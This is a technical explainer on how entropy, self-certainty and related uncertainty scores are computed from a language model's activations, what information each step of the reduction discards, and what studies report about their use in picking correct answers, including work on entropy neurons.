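# Whether single-number uncertainty scores summarise a language model's internal activations

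## The scores, the activations, and what it means for one to summarise the other

An uncertainty score is a single number, calculated from a language model's output probabilities, that measures the model's confidence in the text it generates. Two common scores are entropy, which is high when confidence is low, and self-certainty, which is high when confidence is high. Both take little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities to generate text, and neither requires known correct answers. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) uses such a score to pick one answer out of many. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose each next step in a chain of reasoning, and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang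 and colleagues, 2025) uses one as the only reward in training.

A model computes its probabilities from activations, the intermediate values it produces on the way to its output. A large model computes hundreds of thousands of them for every token of text. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) described the scores as low-dimensional projections of the activations, meaning that the scores drop most of the detail. How much a score leaves out depends on how the computation connects it to the activations and on what one expects a summary to do.

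### From token to probabilities

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model's vocabulary is the fixed list of V tokens it can read and write, where V is often more than 100,000. The model extends a text by one token by running a forward pass, which is one computation through all its layers, from first to last.

The model first looks up each token of the text in a table of vectors. The token's row in that table is its first hidden state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The hidden state then goes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token's hidden state separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which is why researchers also call the running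 total the residual stream.

The neurons are in the feed-forward blocks. Each block expands the hidden state into a longer intermediate vector, and each entry of that vector is one neuron. Chen and colleagues examined a design called SwiGLU, in which a matrix called the gate projection multiplies the block's input. A smooth function then maps strongly negative results to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. For each neuron, a second matrix supplies another factor that multiplies the function's output. The output projection turns the neurons' values back into a vector of the hidden state's length. Each neuron has a fixed direction in this matrix and adds that direction to the hidden state in proportion to its activation.

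After the last layer, only the hidden state at the end of the text matters for the next token. A final normalisation rescales it to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Next comes the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's vector with the normalised hidden state is that token's logit, a raw value that can be positive or negative. Softmax turns the V logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

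pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax converts the logits into the next-token distribution p. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens and logits of 2.83, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 17, 1, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Even a token that makes no sense in context gets a probability slightly above zero. The program draws one token from p, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. A response is one complete sampled output, including its reasoning, and researchers usually score it by averaging the scores of its tokens.

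### Entropy and self-certainty

Entropy measures the spread of the next-token distribution:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens are equally likely. For four tokens, the maximum is 1.386 nats.

Kang and colleagues introduced self-certainty because they wanted to choose the best of N sampled responses without training a separate reward model to grade them. They took the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the probability 1/V, to represent complete uncertainty, and they measured how far p lies from it. Their yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions a and b, KL(a‖b) = Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ/bⱼ): the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged with the weights that a supplies. It is zero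 only when a and b are identical, and it generally changes when a and b trade places. Self-certainty puts the uniform distribution first:

KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V pⱼ)

Entropy turns out to be a distance from uniform as well, with the two distributions the other way round. The derivation takes one line, and *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets it out in an appendix:

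KL(p‖U) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / (1/V)) = Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ + log V = log V − H(p)

Hence H(p) = log V − KL(p‖U). Since log V is constant for a given model, ranking texts by low entropy is the same as ranking them by high KL(p‖U).

Entropy and self-certainty differ only in the order of the arguments to the KL divergence, which determines how each token is weighted. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. Self-certainty gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same weight, 1/V, so a token with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as the most likely one.

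### Where the two scores disagree

Four tokens are enough to make the scores contradict each other:

| Next-token distribution | Entropy, H(p) | KL(p‖U) | Self-certainty, KL(U‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.588 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| (0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.708 | 0.679 | 2.415 |

The distribution with one clear favourite is more certain by entropy, but the other is much more certain by self-certainty. Both scores are valid. Someone betting on the next token would much prefer the first distribution, which gives its favourite a probability of 0.85. The second is effectively a coin toss between two tokens, but it gives the remaining two almost no probability, which raises its self-certainty.

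Self-certainty rises without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero. Suppose the two probabilities of 0.001 shrink to 0.000001 and the freed probability goes to the leading pair. The model's text would hardly change, since the two unlikely tokens together came up only twice in a thousand draws to begin with. Entropy also hardly changes, falling from 0.708 to 0.693, but self-certainty jumps from 2.415 to 5.868. This happens because −p log p goes to zero as p does, whereas −log p keeps growing. In terms of the logits, self-certainty equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, minus log V, so pushing down the logits of thousands of irrelevant tokens raises the score.

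In a real vocabulary, nearly every token is irrelevant in this sense. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, however large the vocabulary. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) builds a theorem on this bound. With 150,000 tokens and δ = 0.001, at most 1,000 tokens reach the threshold, so at least 149,000 of the terms in the self-certainty sum, more than 99%, come from irrelevant tokens.

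The scores tend to move together when training changes one of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that rewarding a model for self-certainty also lowers its entropy, assuming the model has a separate adjustable parameter for every combination of context and token. Real networks share parameters across contexts, so the proof suggests a tendency but doesn't guarantee it for a given model. The proof also doesn't cover how the scores rank a trained model's responses, where Kang and colleagues found a practical difference. In a test of one model on one dataset, they drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems and used each score to pick the best of the first N. Self-certainty was the only score whose picks kept improving as N rose to 32 and 64. Negative entropy and the other scores also favoured longer responses, while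 self-certainty was largely unaffected by length.

The name "self-certainty" is now also used for a second formula. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the negative log-probabilities of only the k most probable tokens at each position, and noted that the average over a response is also called self-certainty. In the four-token example with k = 2, this formula gives 1.579 for the distribution with one favourite and 0.695 for the coin toss. Like entropy, and unlike the original definition, it therefore rates the distribution with one favourite as more certain. A finding about one formula may not hold for the other.

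### Three meanings of "summarise"

In the weakest sense, a score summarises the activations if it is a function of them, meaning that the same activations always yield the same score. Entropy and self-certainty both meet this condition, because the last hidden state determines the logits, which determine p, which determines both scores. Meeting it shows very little, since the third decimal place of a single neuron's value is also a function of the activations but is not a summary of them in any ordinary sense.

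A stronger claim is that the score tracks some activation quantity across cases, so that responses with a high score also have, for example, few active neurons. Only measurement can establish that, usually with the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means no straight-line relation, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other explains, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

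The most demanding sense refers to a purpose. A score keeps everything needed for a purpose if someone who already has the score would gain nothing by looking at the activations as well. Let Y stand for whether a response is right, S for its score and A for the activations. The condition is then

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Statisticians call such a summary sufficient for Y.

The total on a supermarket receipt summarises the basket in some senses but not others. It is a function of what is in the basket, and over a day's customers it tracks the number of items, since fuller baskets cost more. But it doesn't help a dinner guest with a peanut allergy, because two baskets can both come to £40 when only one contains peanuts. The same total is all the cashier needs to collect the money. Whether it is a good summary depends on what it is used for.

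If the itemised receipt listed "biscuits" without their ingredients, it would help the guest no more than the total does, so the guest would lose nothing by seeing only the total. Similarly, an uncertainty score may be poor at picking out right answers because it threw information away, or because the activations held nothing better. We can only tell which by comparing the score with the activations.

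Training a model to increase its self-certainty can make that score an unreliable guide to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues rewarded the base version of Qwen2.5-3B for self-certainty alone, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on the MATH validation problems fell to zero. These runs do not show whether the failing models' activations would have revealed the problem.

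Whether a higher or lower score is better can depend on what the score is used for. In *IRIS*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2025) trained an image-generating model to lower its self-certainty, because the images it was most certain about were plain and uniform. The model improved by 13.3% on one image benchmark and by 28.8% on another.

### Measuring what a score keeps

The condition for sufficiency is almost impossible to meet if taken literally. The activations include the vectors for every token of the question, so a reader of unlimited skill could ignore the model's work, solve the problem from scratch and check the answer. No single number could do as well as that reader, so researchers ask only whether a simple reader of the activations does better than the score.

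The usual simple tool for reading a property from hidden states is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train for the purpose. A linear probe for correctness multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the response is right. Researchers test the probe on responses that were not used in its training. If it performs well, the hidden state contains the information in a form the probe can read, but this does not show that the model uses it. The probe's weights are not part of the model, and the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by altering that part of the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

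Researchers usually compare a probe with a score using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on the scale of either one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked positive case, here a correct response, gets a higher value than a randomly picked negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers first flip the sign of scores that are high when the model is unsure, such as entropy.

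An AUROC depends heavily on which cases are compared. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are right, and all ten score 1. One response to the hard question is right, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within either question, because every response to the same question has the same score. The score separates easy questions from hard ones but is useless for choosing among answers to the same question. A high pooled AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a score can help someone pick out the right answers to a given question.

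Zhou and colleagues then computed the stricter, within-question figure for five models on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. They calculated both entropy and self-certainty from the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so the rest of the vocabulary had no direct effect on either score. For Qwen3-8B, self-certainty reached 0.672, while negative entropy reached 0.499, no better than guessing. The gap was nearly the same for Qwen3-32B, at 0.644 against 0.502. For Gemma 4-E4B, the two were close, with negative entropy slightly ahead at 0.666 against 0.655. Entropy's failure on one model therefore doesn't show that every single-number score fails on that model, or that entropy fails on every model.

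## How activations become one number, and what each step discards

Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and a hidden state of 2,560 entries. According to its published configuration, each layer's feed-forward block has 9,728 neurons, so a forward pass produces 350,208 neuron activations for every token. An uncertainty score reduces these to one number per token, and then usually to one number per response, discarding different information at each step.

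| Step | Values in | Values out | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks add to the hidden state | 350,208 neuron activations, plus attention outputs | 2,560 | Which neuron or layer contributed what |
| Final normalisation | 2,560 | 2,560 | The hidden state's overall scale |
| Unembedding | 2,560 | 151,936 | Nearly all movement along some directions |
| Softmax | 151,936 | 151,936 | Any constant added to every logit |
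| Entropy or self-certainty | 151,936 | 1 | Which token has which probability, and most of the distribution's shape |
| Averaging over T tokens | T | 1 | Order, extremes and length |

### From neurons to logits

The first loss comes from addition. After the last layer, the hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of 72 blocks. An entry of 2 could come from one neuron that adds 2, or from one that adds 5 and another that subtracts 3. If two patterns of activation lead to the same final hidden state, everything computed from that state is identical, including the score. The loss is smaller than the number of neurons suggests, though, because a block's 9,728 neurons all depend on the same input of 2,560 entries, which is enough to fix all their values.

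The final normalisation comes next. Qwen3 models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides each entry of the hidden state h by the root mean square of all d entries and multiplies the result by a learned weight gᵢ:

ĥᵢ = gᵢ hᵢ / √((1/d) Σₖ hₖ² + ε)

RMSNorm keeps the direction of the hidden state h and discards its length. Doubling h doubles the numerator and, apart from ε, the denominator, so the result stays the same. With weights of 1, for example, the two-entry states (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13). The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and length would affect the result only if the mean square of the entries were about as small as ε. In Qwen3-4B, ε is 0.000001, and the mean square of a final hidden state is normally far larger. GPT-2 and some other older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average entry from every entry, so it also discards any amount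 that all the entries have in common.

The unembedding matrix then turns 2,560 values into 151,936 logits. If the matrix has full rank, as large learned matrices normally do, this step loses no information, because someone with the matrix and all the logits could solve for the normalised hidden state. (A later section covers what researchers have read from logits in practice.) But changing the hidden state in some directions moves the logits much more than changing it by the same amount in others. Suppose the hidden state has two entries and the four tokens have the vectors (1, 0.01), (−1, 0.02), (0.5, −0.01) and (−0.5, −0.02). Raising the first entry by 1 moves two of the logits by 1. Raising the second entry by 1 moves no logit by more than 0.02 and changes the ratio between any two probabilities by at most about 4%.

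Rounding can remove the small differences that remain in the logits. Many programs compute logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a change of 0.02 to a logit of 20 usually disappears. Some neurons write mainly to directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. They affect the score through the normalisation instead, as described in the next section.

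### From logits to a score

Softmax discards the logits' common level. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the total:

exp(zⱼ + c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ + c) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 12.83, 10, 10 and 10 therefore give the same probabilities as 2.83, 0, 0 and 0. The probabilities still determine the differences between logits, since log pⱼ − log pₖ = zⱼ − zₖ. Zhou and colleagues used the difference between the logits of the most probable token and the twentieth most probable as a score. Averaged over whole responses from five models, this score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones to the same question about as well as self-certainty did. Both had an AUROC of 0.615.

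They also varied which token they compared with the most probable one. On a separate set of responses, moving from the third most probable token to the hundredth raised the AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.626, with nearly all of the rise occurring by the eleventh. Keeping only the top 20 tokens, as many implementations do, probably makes little difference for this purpose.

The largest reduction comes when 151,936 probabilities become one number. Entropy and self-certainty are sums with one term per token, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Both scores therefore stay the same if the probabilities change places among the tokens. Suppose two models with a vocabulary of only four tokens have to name the capital of Australia:

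| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Entropy** | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| **Self-certainty** | 0.901 | 0.901 |

The two models get identical scores, although the first will usually be right and the second will usually be wrong. Any other formula that treats all tokens alike would also give them equal scores. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) makes the general point that entropy depends only on the model's own distribution, whereas correctness depends on an external set of valid answers. These definitions don't guarantee that low entropy goes with right answers. Whether it does depends on how a particular model turned out after training.

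Reading the response recovers part of this loss, because the text shows which token the model produced, but it doesn't show the alternatives. An even split between "car" and "automobile" has an entropy of 0.693, and so does an even split between "guilty" and "innocent". Entropy also doesn't determine the probability of the most likely token. A distribution in which one token has a probability of about 0.81 and three others share the rest equally has the same entropy as an even split between two tokens.

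### How many hidden states share a score

Many different hidden states can produce the same score. Requiring the score to equal 0.588, for example, puts one equation on the d entries of the hidden state. One equation generally removes one dimension, just as the points exactly one metre from a lamp form a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The hidden states with a given score therefore generally form a family of d − 1 dimensions, which is 2,559 for Qwen3-4B.

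Calculus gives the same answer. At an ordinary hidden state, the score rises fastest in one direction, and a very small step at right angles to that direction leaves the score almost unchanged. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, 2,559 independent directions are at right angles to it. This argument requires the score to change smoothly with the hidden state, as entropy and self-certainty do. It can fail where the score is at its maximum or minimum, because there may be no direction of fastest rise there, and the family of hidden states with the same score can be smaller.

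One of the 2,559 dimensions is the hidden state's length, which the normalisation has already discarded except for the tiny effect of ε. Moving along the other 2,558 generally changes the next-token distribution but not its score. Reporting both entropy and self-certainty adds a second equation, which still leaves 2,558 dimensions, including length.

However, a model reaches only some of these possible hidden states. Latitude alone leaves a whole circle of possible places on Earth, but it gives the exact position of a train on a north-south line. If the hidden states that a model produces on real text lay along a similar line, we could recover nearly everything about them from one score. The count therefore shows how much a score could lose, but not how much the hidden states vary in practice among responses with the same score.

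The scores, by construction, come from the activations and lose information, so Chen and colleagues' description of them as low-dimensional projections would hold for any model and any data. Only experiments can show which features of the activations differ between responses with the same score, and whether knowing those features would help anyone judge an answer.

### What averaging over a response discards

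Everything so far concerns a single token. Averaging over a response, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, causes a separate loss. It would occur even if each token's score captured that token's activations perfectly. Two responses of five tokens each illustrate it:

| | Entropy at each token | Mean | Highest value | Mean of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
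| Response B | 0.1, 0.1, 2.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

In response A, entropy starts high and falls with every token. In response B, it is close to zero except at the third token, where it is about that of a random choice among eight tokens. The two responses have the same mean entropy. The other two summaries distinguish them but give opposite rankings, since A has the lower peak and B has the lower entropy at the end. Reversing the order of the values in A would leave its mean and peak unchanged, but the response would then end at its highest entropy.

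The longer the response, the less a short stretch affects the mean. If entropy is 2 nats higher on 50 tokens of a 10,000-token response, the mean rises by 0.01 nats.

The mean also depends on the kind of text in the response. Zhou and colleagues sorted 6.6 billion generated tokens by the characters in them. Mean entropy was 0.54 nats for ordinary words, 0.24 for punctuation and formatting, 0.16 for mathematical symbols and 0.05 for digits. For words that the tokeniser split in two, it was 0.45 at the first piece and 0.05 at the second, which often just completes the spelling. A response full of calculations can therefore have a lower mean entropy than one made up mostly of words, even if the model's uncertainty about the answer is no lower.

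Correcting for this helped only somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues gave words, formatting, symbols and digits equal weight in the logit-gap average, the within-question AUROC rose for four of the five models (from 0.568 to 0.591 for Gemma 4-26B, for example) and fell for the fifth. Leaving out digits and a small category of leftover tokens raised the AUROC in only eight or nine of the 15 model-dataset combinations, depending on the score.

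### Beginnings and endings

A token's position affects how useful its score is. Zhou and colleagues compared scores from the first and last 1,000 tokens of the same responses to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.500 over the first 1,000 tokens, which is no better than chance, and 0.626 over the last 1,000, slightly better than the 0.615 for the whole response.

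Entropy's within-question AUROC rose from 0.532 for whole responses to 0.589 for the last 1,000 tokens, with an improvement in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Self-certainty's rose by only 0.012, with an improvement in nine. Some of entropy's poor performance as a whole-response score therefore comes from the averaging, although entropy still trailed self-certainty over the last 1,000 tokens. For Gemma 4-26B, the logit gap performed worse over the last 1,000 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.533 compared with 0.568 over the whole response.

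Deleting the final answer, which is usually in the ending, left the logit gap's average AUROC at 0.628, so the answer doesn't seem to explain the difference. AUROC also rose within the closing summary that follows the reasoning, from 0.537 in the first quarter to 0.621 in the last. A summary's content changes as it goes on, so this rise could be due to position, content or both.

The beginning of a response helps distinguish easier questions from harder ones. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of questions that a model answered correctly at different rates, and calculated how often the easier question had the higher mean score. Guessing gives 0.5. The logit gap reached 0.723 using only the first 1,000 tokens, close to its 0.740 for whole responses. Entropy did better on the first 1,000 tokens than on whole responses, with 0.708 compared to 0.664. A whole-response average thus mixes early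 information about the question with weaker, later information about the answer.

One sampling method uses this difference. For each question, a program generates responses until 32 have an opening score above a threshold, or until it has generated 256. It then weights each response's vote by the rank of its score over the last 500 tokens. The method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 17.6% as many tokens. The opening scores produced the entire reduction in tokens, and the scores over the last 500 tokens added about one percentage point of accuracy.

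*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) divided each response to the AIME 2025 problems into ten equal parts and found that confidence rose more towards the end of correct responses than towards the end of wrong ones.

### The least confident stretch

A mean can also hide a brief breakdown in the middle of a response, like the spike in response B. Fu and colleagues designed DeepConf to catch such breakdowns. It averages their confidence measure, which is based on the k most probable tokens, over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and scores the response by its lowest window average. The method then keeps the 10% of responses with the highest scores and takes a vote among their answers, weighted by confidence.

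They tested five models on four mathematics competitions and, for three of the models, on GPQA-Diamond, which makes 23 combinations. For each question they drew 512 responses from a pool of 4,096 and repeated the draw 64 times. They also tried other ways of scoring a response before keeping the top 10%:

| Part of the response that determines its score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None: all 512 responses vote equally | 83.0% |
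| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Whole response | 83.9% |
| Least confident window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Last 10% of tokens | 84.6% |

The least confident window beat the whole-response average by half a point overall, but did worse in some individual results. On the HMMT 2025 competition problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 92.0% with the least confident window, 80.3% with the whole-response average and 92.9% with an equal vote. For DeepSeek-8B on the same problems, the whole-response average was better, at 84.3% against 79.0%. The paper's headline result, 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, came from scoring the last 2,048 tokens. The whole-response average reached 97.9%, a difference of less than one problem on a set of 30.

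Scoring a response by its least confident window lets a program abandon the response as soon as one window falls below a threshold, whereas a whole-response average requires a finished response. Fu and colleagues set the threshold for each question from 16 complete responses and stopped sampling once the votes largely agreed. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 than with 512 full responses and an equal vote, and its accuracy was 97.9% instead of 97.1%.

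A score can rank responses well and still improve voting only slightly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five responses to one question, four of which share the same wrong answer. If the correct response scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

### The shape of the whole sequence

Other researchers have tried to use the full sequence of scores instead of one stretch. The uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics holds that speakers spread information evenly through what they say to avoid overloading the listener. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether good machine reasoning has the same property. They split each response into steps at the blank lines, averaged the token entropies within each step, and rescaled these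 averages so that the lowest in each response became 0 and the highest became 1.

They calculated two measures from the rescaled values. The first, variance, measures how unevenly entropy is spread over the whole response. The second counts abrupt jumps, meaning changes between neighbouring steps that lie more than three standard deviations from the average change. Because of the rescaling, neither measure changes if every step's entropy is doubled or increased by the same amount. Both therefore describe the shape of the sequence and not its average level.

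For each question they sampled five responses and used a score to choose one. These are the shares of AIME 2025 problems that the chosen response got right, averaged over three runs:

| Rule for choosing one of five responses | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice: average of all responses | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Highest self-certainty | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
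| Lowest entropy | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Fewest abrupt jumps | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Most abrupt jumps | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Highest variance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The better responses changed smoothly from one step to the next but were uneven overall. Gwak and colleagues attribute the unevenness to a period of high-entropy exploration, after which the model commits to one answer and entropy falls almost to zero. Their claim that selection by shape wins on every benchmark is too strong. In their own results on AIME 2025, self-certainty did better than choosing the response with the fewest jumps, by 0.73 to 0.69 for Qwen3-4B and by 0.45 to 0.41 for Qwen3-1.7B. Each of these gaps, like several others in the table, is only one or two problems out of 30. The jump count may also favour short responses, because a response with more steps has more chances to jump.

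In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) used a small neural network to find the useful shapes in sequences of token confidences. The network received only the confidences from the end of a response, up to 2,048 of them, each calculated from the 20 most probable tokens at that position. It did not receive the question, the text or the hidden states. The responses came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which answered 1,200 questions, 128 times each, from each of GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. Training used 600 questions from each dataset, and testing used 300 others.

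At every input length from 4 to 2,048 tokens, the network separated correct from incorrect responses better than a plain average over the end of the response did. Its advantage in voting was much smaller:

| Voting method, 128 responses per question | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Best fixed confidence rule | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Network's scores as weights | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

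The network beat the plain average by about two questions out of 300 on GSM8K and MMLU, and by about one on MATH. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice reading problems with tempting wrong options, both methods were only slightly better than guessing for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the network did much better at almost every input length, while the plain average caught up only when it covered the longest stretches.

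The network received no hidden states or neuron values, so all of its improvement over the average came from the scores themselves. A probe of the activations that outperforms a response's mean entropy may therefore be using information that the output probabilities lack, or only information that the averaging discarded. To distinguish these cases, researchers also need to compare the probe with a model that takes the full sequence of token scores as input.

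*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured entropy as the model's uncertainty over its final answer after each step of reasoning. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high when this entropy fell at every step, but the total drop had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Keeping only the responses whose entropy fell at every step raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, while selecting responses by their entropy at the last step raised it by 2.2.

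*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, found the same link between shape and correctness in three standard models on two test sets. But measured by AUROC, the last step's entropy did better than the test for a steady fall in all eight combinations of model and test set, and in seven of the eight it also did better than a count of the steps at which entropy rose. The eight combinations include a fourth model, for which entropy fell steadily in only about one response in a hundred.

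## Neurons that raise or lower entropy

A few neurons near the end of the network, called entropy neurons, strongly affect entropy but hardly affect which token is most probable. They are the best-understood case of a single neuron's activation changing an uncertainty score.

### How an entropy neuron works

An entropy neuron typically has large output weights, so when active it adds a long vector to the hidden state. This vector lies mostly along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so it hardly affects the logits directly. But it makes the hidden state longer, and the final normalisation divides every entry by a number that grows with that length. This shrinks everything the rest of the model added to the hidden state.

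Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the unembedding ignores the fourth entry. The root mean square is 0.87, and RMSNorm with weights of 1 gives (1.15, 1.15, 1.15, 0). Now an entropy neuron adds 3 to the fourth entry. The root mean square doubles to 1.73, and the normalised state becomes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 1.73). The three entries that affect the logits are half as large as before, so every logit halves:

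| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.831, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 | 0.595 | 1.049 |
| Neuron active | 2, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.579, 0.213, 0.129, 0.078 | 1.110 | 0.285 |

The tokens stay in the same order, but the distribution is flatter. Shrinking the logits always has this effect on entropy. If b is the factor that multiplies every logit z, then

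dH/db = −b Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the probabilities that the factor b produces. The variance is positive unless all the logits are equal, so a smaller b means a higher entropy. Raising a model's temperature setting does the same thing, because it divides the logits by a larger number before softmax.

The same mechanism can also lower entropy. If the fourth entry is already 3, a neuron that adds −3 to it shortens the hidden state, doubles the logits and lowers entropy. Whether a neuron raises or lowers entropy therefore depends on the existing hidden state.

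### The discovery in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues introduced the term "entropy neuron" in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They were examining neurons with unusually large weights, which they expected to be important because training penalises large weights. In a replica of GPT-2 Medium, which has 98,304 neurons, one last-layer neuron had the 15th-largest weights but changed the logits more evenly than any other neuron. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing.

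They then fixed its activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the divisor in the final normalisation and raised entropy, while the rank of the true next token barely changed. A neuron one layer earlier had the opposite effect. It writes in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.89, where −1 is exactly opposite.

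Setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value shows what effects the neuron can have, but not whether it has them on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues noted this limitation, and also saw cases in which a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered entropy.

### Holding the normalisation fixed

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the effect really passes through the normalisation. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For each neuron, they replaced its activation with its average and measured the change in loss, which is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. This gave the neuron's total effect, T. They then repeated the replacement but kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value, which left only the direct effect,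 D. The share that passes through the normalisation is

1 − D/T

For example, if the loss changes by 0.10 in the first test and 0.02 in the second, the share is 80%. For the random neurons, the two effects hardly differed. For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B. It was only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect happens some other way, so the simple example above describes those models less well.

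GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix scales each of 768 independent directions by its own factor, which is close to zero for about a dozen of them. Stolfo and colleagues also found that all six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. The number of such directions in a model may depend on its training. The researchers compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, a technique that sets random values to zero during training. The version trained with dropout had lower factors, especially among the ten or so smallest.

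### A brake on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token sequence, so that they could observe these neurons without forcing their activations to a high value. GPT-2 Small's entropy is much lower on the second copy. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable.

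One entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, becomes more active during the second copy and partly offsets this drop. Capping its activation at its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to 70%, and capping it in natural text containing a repeated six-token phrase reduced entropy by up to 20%. Disabling the strongest induction head cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, which shows that induction heads help activate it. Capping two other entropy neurons had the opposite effect, slightly raising entropy on the second copy.

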